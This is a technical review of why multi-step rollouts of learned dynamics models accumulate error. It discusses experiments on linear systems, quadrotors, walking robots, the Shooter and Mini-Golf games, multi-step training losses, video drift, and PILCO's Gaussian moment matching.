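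All the error in the table comes from noise that occurs after we make the forecast, not from a faulty model. If a learned model has a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9, its point forecast has an additional error of $(0.95^h - 0.9^h)^2\,V$. This is largest at step 13, where it is $0.07V$, compared with $0.94V$ from the noise. *SkyJEPA* describes compounding error as intrinsic to models that feed their predictions back in as inputs, but in this example the error from the model shrinks toward zero after that step.

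The same calculation explains much of the rise near instability. For a pole of $\rho$, the long-run variance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the noise variance, which is 1.3 times for a pole of 0.5, 5.3 times for 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99. With a pole of 1.1 there is no long-run distribution, and after 50 steps even a perfect model's squared error is about 65,600 times the noise variance.

A forecast can therefore be poor even when its error has stopped growing. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the predictions are already useless for control by the time the error levels off. The best point forecast then no longer depends on the present state, so always predicting the average would do just as well.

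Lambert and colleagues also didn't test whether a model predicts the correct state distribution. Even for networks that output a distribution, they fed only the expected value into the next step and scored the resulting point forecast. In the table, the sampled rollout has twice the error of the best point forecast, yet it is the only forecast that draws from the correct distribution at every step. The study therefore doesn't directly test Ruggeri and colleagues' claim, which is about state distributions.

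### What the networks could not have learned

Lambert and colleagues drew new matrices $A$ and $B$ for every trajectory, keeping only the pole fixed. The same action might push a variable up in one trajectory and down in the next, and the current state and action, which are a one-step model's only inputs, don't show which will happen. The model therefore predicts best by mostly ignoring the action and multiplying the state by about $\rho$. If the pole is 0.25, five steps of this shrink the starting state to about a thousandth of its size. The neural network's forecast is then almost the same as that of the model that always predicts zero, so it is not surprising that they scored about the same.

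When Lambert and colleagues set $B$ to zero, so that actions had no effect, the error fell by a factor of about 100, but its shape over time stayed similar. Most of the error in the main experiment therefore came from missing information. The noise was so small that a model given three earlier steps could have estimated the unknown entries fairly well.

This also explains why the default noise hardly mattered. With the distributions that Lambert and colleagues state, the variance of an action's push is about 3,300 times that of the noise. But they also report that raising the noise from 10 to 15 times its default made the error 15 times as high. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because the change should increase the total variance of the disturbances by only about 4 per cent.

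Errors also level off in the one-variable example, where the system is fixed and fully known, so that finding doesn't depend on this design. But the level they reached under this design is weak evidence of how well a network can learn a single system whose dynamics don't change.

### Quadrotors

Lambert and colleagues also used recordings from two real robots, one of which was the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor. Their model predicted its three orientation angles from the previous angles and the four motor voltages. The flights lasted one to five seconds, and most ended with the drone out of control. For the same number of steps, rollouts were more accurate with data recorded at a lower frequency, even though these rollouts covered more time. The drone turns further between two widely spaced measurements, so sensor noise hides less of the change. Lambert and colleagues describe these results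 as accuracy on a training set, so accuracy on new flights may be lower.

The three angles also leave out how fast the drone is turning. A drone tilted by five degrees may be tipping over or righting itself, and the model cannot tell which. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses how hidden variables affect rollouts in stable linear systems. In one example, the system has two state variables and a pole of 0.9, but the model receives only a noisy measurement of the first variable. Even with unlimited data, the one-step model learns to multiply each measurement by 0.99, which is the best possible choice for a single step. But after 50 steps, the rollout predicts 57 per cent of the starting measurement, while the best linear forecast from that measurement is 3 per cent.

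A later study of the Crazyflie used a fuller state. Busetto, Cereda and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark*, recorded data from a 45-gram version at 100 steps per second, including its position, velocity, orientation and rate of turning. They trained models on three flight patterns and tested them on a fourth, predicting up to 50 steps, or half a second, ahead. A plain neural network's average orientation error was 0.13 degrees after one step, 1.9 degrees after ten and 13 degrees after 50. Between steps 10 and 50, the horizon grew fivefold and the error grew almost sevenfold, so the error had not levelled off.

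Busetto and colleagues' results support two of the earlier findings. One is that simple baselines are hard to beat on some variables. Added up over the 50 steps, the error in the rate of turning was 29.1 for a no-change forecast, 29.0 for a network that corrects a physical model, 35.6 for the plain network and 35.8 for a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory. However, every learned model predicted position far better than the no-change forecast did.

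No model was best throughout. The recurrent network's orientation error was three times that of the plain network after one step, but lower in total over 50 steps. Picking the model with the lower one-step error would have meant picking the worse one for predicting orientation over 50 steps. However, Busetto and colleagues trained their networks on whole 50-step windows, so these aren't ordinary one-step models.

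Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained a model to predict a single step ahead and tested it on 26 complete flights held out from training. The root-mean-square position error was 0.117 metres after half a second, 0.299 after one second and 0.739 after two seconds, or 200 steps. Each doubling of the horizon multiplied the error by about 2.5. This is faster than linear growth but much slower than exponential growth, in which a factor of 2.5 over the first doubling would be followed by a factor of more than 6 over the second. Shulman counted any error above 2 metres as 2 metres, which lowers the later figures.

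To measure how much a model benefits from having seen the test flights, he also replaced a quarter of the training data with excerpts from them. This lowered the error after one second by 12 per cent, although the 95 per cent interval for the difference just included zero.

### Walking robots

The other real robot in Lambert and colleagues' study was the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot walking at a trot. Its state has 52 variables and its action 60, and the dataset had 3,800 points, which is very few for a network with 112 inputs. Lambert and colleagues cut the recording into episodes of 50 steps and found that models predicting the next state directly performed worse because of the large number of variables.

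Later results for four-legged robots differ widely. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), the error grew with the horizon, so the method used rollouts of at most four steps. *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) compared several models in simulation and found that error compounded severely in one of them. But *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that 85-step rollouts for two robots, ANYmal-D and Unitree Go1, stayed close to the true motion and deviated only slightly near the end.

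These experiments used different robots, models and training data, so they don't isolate the cause of the difference. The type of motion is one plausible factor. A well-controlled walking robot keeps returning to the same cycle of steps, so small disturbances tend to fade, whereas nothing corrects a quadrotor's position error when the model replays recorded motor commands.

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* also reports an error divided by the variance of each robot's motion, and finds that this error accumulates little over the prediction window used in training. Always predicting the robot's average state would score about 1 on this scale, so a flat error curve shows that the model still predicts something about the motion only if it stays well below 1. If the curve levels off near 1, it shows only that the robot's movements are limited.

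## Models that take their own predictions as input

A model that predicts almost perfectly from real states can still fail within a few steps of a rollout, because it may predict states that never occur in reality and then take them as input.

Suppose that at each step a rollout has a 2 per cent chance of leaving the region the data cover, and never returns once it has left. After 10 steps 18 per cent of rollouts have left, and after 50 steps the share is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64 per cent. A test on recorded states doesn't measure the model's accuracy outside the region, because all of the test's inputs come from inside it.

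The share of rollouts outside the region depends heavily on the assumption that they never return. If a rollout outside the region has a 50 per cent chance of returning at each step, the share never rises above 4 per cent. A model that recovers from its errors can therefore be useful for long rollouts even if it makes as many errors as one that doesn't recover.

### The Shooter game

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets upward at three targets, losing 1 point for each bullet fired and earning 10 for each hit. Each target has a bullseye, a white dot that moves back and forth across it, and a hit in the same column as the bullseye earns another 10 points.

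The model predicts each pixel of the next image separately, using the 7 × 7 pixels around it in the current image. This is enough to predict everything except the bullseyes. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, its next position depends on which way it is moving, and a single image doesn't show that. The best the model can do is give the left and right positions a probability of one half each.

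This is a small error for a single step. But the model draws each pixel independently, so it draws a bullseye on both sides a quarter of the time and on neither side another quarter. Half of the simulated images therefore show a target with two bullseyes or none, which never happens in the game. If all three bullseyes are in the middle, at most one simulated image in eight could occur in the game.

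The training data contain no images with impossible targets, so the model's predictions around one are little more than guesses. These predictions add more errors to the next image, making it even less like a real one. After a few steps, the targets have usually disappeared.

To choose an action, the agent simulates 15-step rollouts that begin with each possible action and continue with random ones, and compares the average returns. A bullet takes several steps to reach a target, and by then the simulated target is probably gone, so firing seems to lose a point and gain nothing. The model is useless for planning even though it has the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type.

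### Training on simulated states

A different model of the same type could make the same errors on real images but still predict an ordinary target when its input shows an impossible one. To find such a model, Talvitie uses a method he calls hallucinated replay:

1. Start the game and the model in the same state, and give both the same sequence of actions.
2. At step $t$, the game is in the true state $s_t$ and the model's rollout is in the simulated state $z_t$.
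3. Carry out the next action $a_t$ in the game and record the true next state $s_{t+1}$.
4. Add a training example with the input $(z_t, a_t)$ and the target $s_{t+1}$. Ordinary training would use $s_t$ as the input.
5. Let the model predict $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, and continue from step 2.
6. Retrain the model on the collected examples, plan with the new model, and collect more.

If $z_t$ contains a target with two bullseyes, the target in the true next image has only one, so the model learns to turn impossible targets back into ordinary ones. It still can't predict which way a bullseye will move.

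Talvitie also proves that errors on simulated states give a better bound on the value error than errors on real states. The proof requires a deterministic environment and a sequence of actions that doesn't depend on the state. Let $M$ be the largest reward and $T$ the length of the rollout. The error in the model's value estimate is then at most

$$2M \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big],$$

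where the term in brackets is the probability that the model misses the true next state. This is never higher than the corresponding bound for real inputs,

$$2M \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (\gamma^t + \gamma^{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The second bound counts each error again at every remaining step, as if a rollout never recovered from an error. With the values from the Shooter experiment, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 15$, an error at the first step has a weight of 6.9 in the second bound and 0.9 in the first.

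In the experiment, ordinary training failed completely when the bullseyes moved, while hallucinated replay produced a good policy. When the bullseyes stood still, the model could represent the game perfectly, and ordinary training did better because hallucinated replay slowed learning with faulty inputs from the model's early rollouts.

The successful version used a separate model for each step of the rollout. When Talvitie used one model for all steps, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even in the game with fixed bullseyes. He attributes this to a feedback loop. If a simulated image has lost its targets, the training example pairs it with a real image that still has them, and the model learns that targets can appear from nothing. Its next rollouts then contain worse images, which lead to worse training examples. Separate models prevent this loop because retraining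 one doesn't change its own inputs. Shortening the training rollouts also helped, and the shortest worked best in this experiment.

### Errors in irrelevant details

Talvitie introduced hallucinated replay in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), using a game called Mini-Golf. The player chooses when to hit a ball. The ball knocks down a wall, bounces back and then has to cross a pit with a sliding cover. The model predicts each pixel from an area extending three columns to either side, which is one column too few to tell whether a ball next to that pixel is about to bounce off the wall.

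The agent played no better than at random with ordinary training, but almost perfectly with hallucinated replay. Hallucinated replay did not make the model's one-step predictions more accurate, and a variant that took its inputs from longer rollouts made them much less accurate. The best variant replaced only one of the two previous images with a simulated one.

Even an error in something irrelevant can ruin a rollout. In another version of the game, the model could predict everything except a column of blinking lights that had no effect on play. In the real game only one light was on at a time, but simulated images showed other combinations. These unfamiliar patterns caused errors in the predictions of neighbouring pixels, and the errors spread until they reached the ball.

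A third version displayed the score at the end of each game. The part of the model that predicted rewards learned to rely on this display, which was always right in the real data but wrong in rollouts. After training with hallucinated replay, it relied on other information, such as the ball's position. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) concludes that, in general, if a model can't represent the environment exactly, learning to predict rewards can't be treated separately from learning to predict states.

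Hallucinated replay didn't help when a half-trained model made small errors across the whole image, or when the neural network was too small to make meaningful predictions.

### Data as Demonstrator

*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced a similar method called Data as Demonstrator. The method runs the model alongside a recorded sequence and pairs each predicted state with the recorded state that should come next. The name refers to imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert but may drift into situations the expert never encountered; here, the recording takes the place of the expert.

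Venkatraman and colleagues report significant improvements in forecasts of dynamical systems and moving video textures. Since the method only adds training examples, it also works for models that can't be trained by gradient descent. The thesis *Training Strategies for Time Series* reports better multi-step predictions from random forests and recurrent neural networks. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems with actions and used the resulting models to control simulated and physical robots.

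For a robot, though, the corrections can conflict with the real data, because a wrong joint angle, unlike a Shooter image with two bullseyes, is usually one the robot could really have. Suppose a joint turns by 1 degree per step, and a rollout is 0.2 degrees ahead of the real joint. The correction teaches the model to predict a turn of only 0.8 degrees from this angle, whereas the real data show a turn of 1 degree. If both examples are equally common, a model that minimises squared error predicts 0.9 degrees. This brings the rollout closer to the recording but makes the prediction from a real state worse.

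### Why random environments are a problem

In a random environment, the simulated and real trajectories can differ even if the model is perfect. Talvitie gives the example of a coin that lands on heads or tails and then stays that way. In half the runs, a perfect model's coin lands on a different side from the real one. Hallucinated replay can then pair a simulated tails with a real heads at the next step. A model that learns only from hallucinated replay will predict that a coin showing tails has a 50 per cent chance of showing heads one step later.

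The same thing happens in the one-variable system $s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t$ plus noise. If a perfect model and the real system start from the same state, drawn from the long-run distribution, and each adds its own random noise, then after $h$ steps they share only what remains of the starting state. The best prediction of the next real state is then $0.9 \times 0.81^h$ times the simulated state, instead of 0.9 times. This factor is 0.31 after five steps and 0.11 after ten, so training the model to predict the next real state from the simulated one pulls its predictions towards the average.

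This harms forecasts that depend on the present state. Before the toss, the retrained coin model still correctly gives heads and tails equal probability at every later step. But once the coin shows heads, it gives heads a probability of 50 per cent at the next step instead of the correct 100 per cent. To explain an action by its likely results, we need forecasts that start from the agent's actual situation, and hallucinated replay can make these forecasts worse in a random environment.

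A random policy can cause the same problem in a deterministic environment if it chooses actions separately for the model and the world. Using one sequence of actions for both avoids this. Measurement noise that doesn't affect later states is harmless. For other kinds of randomness, Talvitie suggests making the simulated outcome match the recorded one, but leaves open how well this would work.

In the one-variable system, feeding back the model's mean prediction instead of a random sample would also be enough. The simulated state after $h$ steps is then $0.9^h s_0$, and the best prediction of the next real state is still 0.9 times that. But this rollout gives only a point forecast, not a distribution over states.

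### Training on the error several steps ahead

Instead of adding simulated states to the data, we can train a one-step model directly on the error of its rollouts. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, start from a recorded state $s_t$, apply the model $h$ times with the recorded actions, and minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j\, \|\hat s_{t+j} - s_{t+j}\|^2,$$

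where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. The model still predicts one step at a time, unlike models that skip the intermediate steps. Hallucinated replay treats the simulated state as a fixed input, but here the gradient passes through all $h$ applications of the model. Training can therefore also change an early prediction in order to improve a later one.

The method was most useful when the observations were noisy. One likely reason is that noisy inputs make a one-step model underestimate how much of the present state persists. Suppose a variable follows $s_{t+1} = 0.95\,s_t$ plus random disturbances, and each measurement adds independent noise with a tenth of the variable's variance. A one-step model fitted to these measurements learns the factor $0.95/1.1 = 0.864$. Over ten steps, its rollout keeps $0.864^{10}$, or 23 per cent, of the measured value, while the best linear forecast keeps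 $0.95^{10}/1.1$, or 54 per cent. A model trained only on the error at step ten learns the factor 0.941, which gives this best forecast. Measurement noise shrinks its forecast once instead of ten times, but its one-step prediction is worse.

Benechehab and colleagues analyse a simpler case in which the starting state $s$ is known exactly and each later state is $\theta$ times the previous one. We can estimate $\theta$ as $o_1/s$ from a noisy measurement $o_1$ after one step or, if $\theta$ is positive, as $\sqrt{o_2/s}$ from a noisy measurement $o_2$ after two steps. For small noise, the variance of the two-step estimate is $1/(4\theta^2)$ times that of the one-step estimate. By their formula, the two-step estimate has lower variance whenever $\theta$ is above one half. At $\theta = 0.9$, it has 31 per cent of the variance of the one-step estimate. However, they state that $\theta$ must be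 much larger than 1 for the two-step estimate to have an advantage, which would rule out every stable system.

They tested the loss on eight datasets from three simulated systems: a cart that swings up a pole, a swimming robot and a running robot. They scored the models by $R^2$, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance, averaged over forecasts of 1 to 50 steps. With noisy observations, the multi-step loss clearly improved this score on seven of the eight datasets, and on five of them the benefit grew with the noise.

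The best weights for the ten-step loss roughly halved from each step to the next. The first four steps then have 94 per cent of the total weight, so the loss mostly measures the error over those steps.

Better predictions hardly improved the agent's return. Benechehab and colleagues tested this only on the cart, where they trained a policy from a fixed dataset. Without noise, the ordinary one-step model led to a return of nearly 700, and models trained with two-step and four-step losses did only marginally better. With 1 per cent noise, all returns fell considerably, and the models with the best prediction scores brought no improvement. Choosing the weights of the ten-step loss to maximise return gave a marginal gain.

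The abstract of this first version nevertheless suggests that multi-step models would be more advantageous with noise. The later *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error* (2024) is more cautious and calls the small effect on return surprising. One possible explanation is that accuracy 50 steps ahead mattered little, because the agent trained its policy on short rollouts and replanned as it acted.

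### From short to long training rollouts

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied how long training rollouts should be. They used about six million recorded transitions from a simulated ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. Their model is a recurrent network with an ensemble of five output layers, and it receives 32 steps of history before it starts to predict.

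After a warm-up phase, their adaptive method ends a training rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, but never before the fourth step. Rollouts start short and grow to a maximum of 32 steps as the model improves. Here disagreement limits the rollouts that train the model, though it can also be used to limit those that train a policy.

They compared this method with training on rollouts of 8 or 32 steps, and with an earlier method, RWM-U, which trains on 32-step rollouts without a warm-up. The table shows root-mean-square errors in standard deviations of the data, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

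| Training rollouts | Error, 32-step forecasts | Error, 160-step forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160. Zymla and colleagues show one rollout in which both this model and the adaptive model follow the robot closely for 32 steps. By step 96, the pose predicted by the 8-step model has collapsed, while the adaptive model is still only about 0.08 radians (5 degrees) off per joint at step 160. The average difference is less dramatic, as the adaptive model's error over 160 steps is only 15 per cent lower than the 8-step model's, and neither average is close to 1.

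The adaptive method also reached the accuracy of the 32-step model with 72 per cent fewer simulated steps. Zymla and colleagues then recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and used them as a fixed schedule for a new model. It was just as accurate, so the improvement doesn't depend on checking the ensemble's disagreement during training. The improvement seems to come from moving from short rollouts to long ones, and the disagreement is a way to find a suitable schedule without trial and error. Talvitie's Shooter experiment also started with short training rollouts, because the early model's long rollouts made no sense.

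As in Benechehab and colleagues' experiment, better long-range predictions did not clearly improve control. Policies trained in the adaptive and fixed-horizon models showed no clear difference. The two experiments cover only one simple control task and one robot, so they don't show that long-range accuracy is unimportant for policies in general. The lower error is still useful to someone who wants to know the robot's state 160 steps ahead.

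Zymla and colleagues also tested a pretrained model from the developers of RWM-U. On the new data, it did about as badly as always predicting the average, even within 32 steps. Training a model on its own rollouts can prepare it for its own errors, but not for recordings that differ too much from its training data.

### Drift in generated video

Some recent world models generate video that shows an agent or a person what might happen next. Many of them generate it piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. During standard training, called teacher forcing, the earlier pieces come from real videos, but in use, the model has only its own output to continue from. Researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias.

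One partial remedy is to corrupt the real frames during training so that the model learns to work with imperfect inputs. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the model generate a video from its own earlier frames during training, then applying a loss to the whole video.

Such a loss can also avoid the problem with random environments. If it measures whether a generated video is plausible, a video in which a coin lands on tails and stays there can score as well as one with heads. Hallucinated replay would penalize the tails video whenever the real coin landed on heads.

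Training on generated frames does not remove all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colours can still shift and images blur when a model trains on its own output, and concludes that the mismatch between training and use is not the only cause. These observations do not show how quickly the faults grow.

A small, consistent error could cause such a shift. If each frame is 0.1 per cent brighter than the one before, the difference between neighbouring frames is invisible. But at 24 frames per second, the picture is 13 per cent brighter after five seconds and more than four times as bright after a minute. This drift might barely increase a loss computed on five-second videos, even though the model trains on the same kind of input it will receive later.

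*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a realistic video can still be an unreliable basis for control if the model loses track of hidden parts of the state or gets the effects of actions wrong. For example, if the model drops a car from its predictions while the car is behind a lorry, every frame may look natural, but a planner could steer into the space where the car should be.

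## PILCO: passing a Gaussian through a learned model

Hallucinated replay and multi-step losses change how a one-step model learns, but the rollout still passes a single state from each step to the next. PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control") passes a distribution instead, and is the classic attempt to compute that distribution by formula rather than by sampling. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used it to learn several control tasks from less than two minutes of experience each.

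PILCO starts with random actions and fits a model to the recorded transitions. It forecasts the state distribution at every step of a trial under the current policy and adds up the expected costs (a cost is a negative reward). Because the forecast is a chain of formulas, PILCO can calculate how the total cost would change with each parameter of the policy. It adjusts the policy until the predicted cost stops falling, runs the new policy once on the real system, refits the model with the added data, and repeats the process.

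### The learned model

PILCO's model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a function called the kernel specifies how similar. With a single input variable, PILCO's kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^2$ is the variance of the function's value before we have data, and the length-scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After training, the mean prediction is $m(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x)$, a sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training input $x_i$, with weights $\beta_i$ that depend on the data. The variance $v(x)$ is small near the training inputs and rises towards $\alpha^2$ far from them.

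PILCO fits a separate Gaussian process for each state variable to predict the change in that variable from the current state and action. The mean prediction is a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training points. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the model predicts almost no change, with high uncertainty.

### One step of the forecast

For a known state and action, the model returns a Gaussian. From the second step on, the input is itself uncertain, and the exact output distribution has no formula, as with a neural network. Its mean and covariance do have formulas, because they require only integrals of products of Gaussian functions. PILCO calculates them and carries the Gaussian with that mean and covariance into the next step, an approximation called moment matching.

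With one input variable that has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the mean predicted change is

$$\mu_\Delta = \mathbb{E}[m(x)] = \sum_i \beta_i\, \frac{\alpha^2\, \ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{2(\ell^2+s^2)}\right).$$

Uncertainty about the input makes each bump lower and wider. If $s = \ell$, for example, the bumps are 71 per cent as high and 1.41 times as wide.

The variance of the change has two parts:

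$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}[v(x)] + \mathrm{Var}[m(x)].$$

The first part is the model's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible inputs. It grows when the forecast reaches states with little data nearby, and it also includes the noise variance if the environment is noisy. The second part arises because different possible inputs lead to different predictions.

The next state is the current state plus the change, so its variance is $s^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, \Delta)$. Suppose the state has mean 2 and variance 1, and the model predicts a change of $-0.5x$ with variance 0.04. The change has mean −1 and variance $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, and its covariance with the state is −0.5. The next state therefore has mean 1 and variance $1 + 0.29 - 1 = 0.29$. Omitting the covariance would give a variance of 1.29, more than four times the correct value.

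A faster method replaces the curve $m$ with its tangent at the mean input, but this can badly underestimate the uncertainty. If the output is $x^2$ and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the true output has mean 1 and variance 2, but the tangent at 0 is flat, so the approximation predicts 0 with no spread. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, found the tangent method five to ten times as fast as moment matching, but it solved a simulated control task in about 83 per cent of test runs, compared with about 95 per cent for moment matching. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) still uses the tangent method because it is fast.

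### Learning from 17.5 seconds of experience

That task was the cart-pole swing-up, in which a pendulum hangs from a cart on a track. The policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it by pushing the cart left and right. PILCO learned to do this on a real cart-pole in a handful of trials, with 17.5 seconds of experience in total. Deisenroth and Rasmussen report that earlier algorithms without prior knowledge of the task needed at least ten times as much. In simulation, PILCO also learned to balance a unicycle with 12 state variables from about 30 seconds of experience, and it kept the unicycle upright in about 93 per cent of 1,000 test runs.

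Deisenroth and colleagues tested what the model's uncertainty contributed by repeating the simulated cart-pole task with only the mean prediction $m$. They still carried forward the uncertainty about the starting state. The success rate was 94.5 per cent with the full model and 0 per cent with only the mean.

The initial random pushes rarely bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the model has to extrapolate there. The mean model then predicts an essentially arbitrary path and gives no sign that it is unreliable. If the path ends far from the target, PILCO's usual cost function doesn't show the policy how to improve. For a state at distance $d$ from the target, this cost is

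$$c = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

which is 0 at the target and almost constant far away. In one dimension with $\sigma_c = 0.25$, a forecast centred 1 unit from the target with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.999. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the forecast overlaps with the target and the expected cost is 0.91. The policy therefore tends to explore uncertain states as long as it is far from the target. Once the forecast is centred on the target, the preference reverses, with an expected cost of 0.07 for the narrow forecast and 0.55 for the wide one.

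The comparison shows that carrying model uncertainty forward was essential for learning this task, but it doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were accurate. A forecast only has to be wide enough to guide the policy towards the target, and the next trial provides data to correct it.

### Two outcomes and one Gaussian

Suppose a pole balanced upright falls to the left or the right with equal probability, and its position afterwards is centered on −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The mean is 0 and the variance is $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. Moment matching replaces the two peaks with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

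| Position | True probability | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0000003 | 0.38 |
| Within 0.3 of −1 or +1 | 0.997 | 0.29 |
| Below −1.5 or above 1.5 | 0.0000003 | 0.14 |

The Gaussian puts 38 per cent of its probability in the middle, where the pole almost never is. If the recorded data contain only fallen poles, the model must extrapolate over much of this region to make the next prediction.

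The wrong shape also makes the next mean and variance wrong. If the next state is the absolute value of the current one, its true mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.1. The Gaussian approximation gives a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Moment matching gives the exact mean and variance for one step from a Gaussian input, but by the next step the true distribution may no longer be close to Gaussian.

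Deisenroth and colleagues observed forecasts with several peaks early in training on a double pendulum. The learned policy later brought the trajectories together into one peak, which a Gaussian fits well. They explain that a wide Gaussian near the target has a high expected cost, so PILCO favours policies that avoid splitting the trajectories. The Gaussian approximation may therefore be good for the final policy but poor for other policies in the same environment.

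### When a mean and covariance are enough

If the cost is the squared distance from a target, its expected value depends only on the mean and the variance. With a target at +1, the expected cost in the example is $1.01 + 1^2 = 2.01$ for both the true distribution and the Gaussian.

For other smooth costs, the error in the Gaussian's expected cost depends on how quickly the cost changes compared with the spread of the states. With PILCO's cost function, a target at +1 and $\sigma_c = 2$, the true expected cost is 0.197 and the Gaussian gives 0.191. With $\sigma_c = 0.25$, the true value is 0.54 and the Gaussian gives 0.85, because the narrower cost changes much more between the peak at +1 and the empty middle.

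Distributions with the same mean and variance can give the same event very different probabilities, depending on their shape. The two-peaked distribution puts almost no probability between −0.5 and 0.5. A variable that is 0 in 99 per cent of cases, and otherwise −10.05 or +10.05 with equal probability, has the same mean and variance but falls in that range 99 per cent of the time.

The mean and variance do limit the probability of events far from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, any distribution puts at most about 11 per cent of its probability three or more standard deviations from its mean. A Gaussian puts only 0.27 per cent there, so an engineer who uses the Gaussian figure for the risk of a crash could underestimate it by a factor of about 40, even with the correct mean and variance. Ruggeri and colleagues accept PILCO's approximations for improving policies but consider them problematic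 for explaining actions.

### Errors that persist from step to step

PILCO also treats the model's uncertainty as independent noise at each step. But the real dynamics are a single fixed function, and a model that underestimates the effect of a push will probably underestimate it again in the next, similar state. Such errors don't cancel, so PILCO's forecast can be too narrow. The covariance in its update accounts for how the predicted change depends on the state, but not for the model error shared by the current state and the next change.

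Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge the problem and reply that moment matching usually overestimates uncertainty, and that PILCO's forecasts were usually not overconfident in simulation. This is reassuring for their tasks, but the two effects may not balance in another system.

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, argue that earlier work was wrong to assume that successive predicted states are independent. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) warns that this assumption can severely degrade uncertainty estimates along a trajectory. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) avoids the assumption by using sampling methods that account for correlations between steps. *Recursive Inference for Heterogeneous Multi-Output GP State-Space Models with Arbitrary Moment Matching*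 (2025) keeps the Gaussian formulas but carries forward the covariance between the state and the learned function. This addresses the persistent errors, but a Gaussian still can't represent two separate outcomes.

### Deep PILCO

PILCO becomes slow with large datasets and many state variables. With $n$ recorded transitions, $D$ inputs and $E$ outputs, the computation for one forecast step grows as $n^2 E^2 D$, so doubling the data quadruples it. The four-legged robot in Lambert and colleagues' study had 112 inputs and 52 outputs. With equal data, each step would take nearly 3,800 times as much computation as for a cart-pole with five inputs and four outputs. Fitting the Gaussian process also takes time proportional to $n^3$, and Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximate version after 300 data points.

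*Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. The method, Deep PILCO, uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Each choice of units gives a slightly different function, and Deep PILCO estimates epistemic uncertainty from the differences between these functions.

Deep PILCO represents the state distribution by a set of samples, called particles, instead of using formulas. Each particle keeps its own dropout pattern throughout the rollout. At every step, the method applies the network to all the particles, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the results, and draws new particles from the Gaussian with these values.

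On the simulated cart-pole, Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials and eventually reached a cost of 0.3 per trial, compared with PILCO's 0.4. Deep PILCO's first 40 trials took 5.85 hours on a GPU, while PILCO's took 20.7 hours on a CPU. The difference in hardware makes it hard to tell how much of the speed-up comes from the method.

Gal and colleagues also tried passing the particles on without fitting a Gaussian to them. The forecast correctly showed the pendulum swinging up clockwise in about half the cases and anticlockwise in the rest. But the policy could hold the pendulum up for only half a second, and it didn't improve within 100 iterations.

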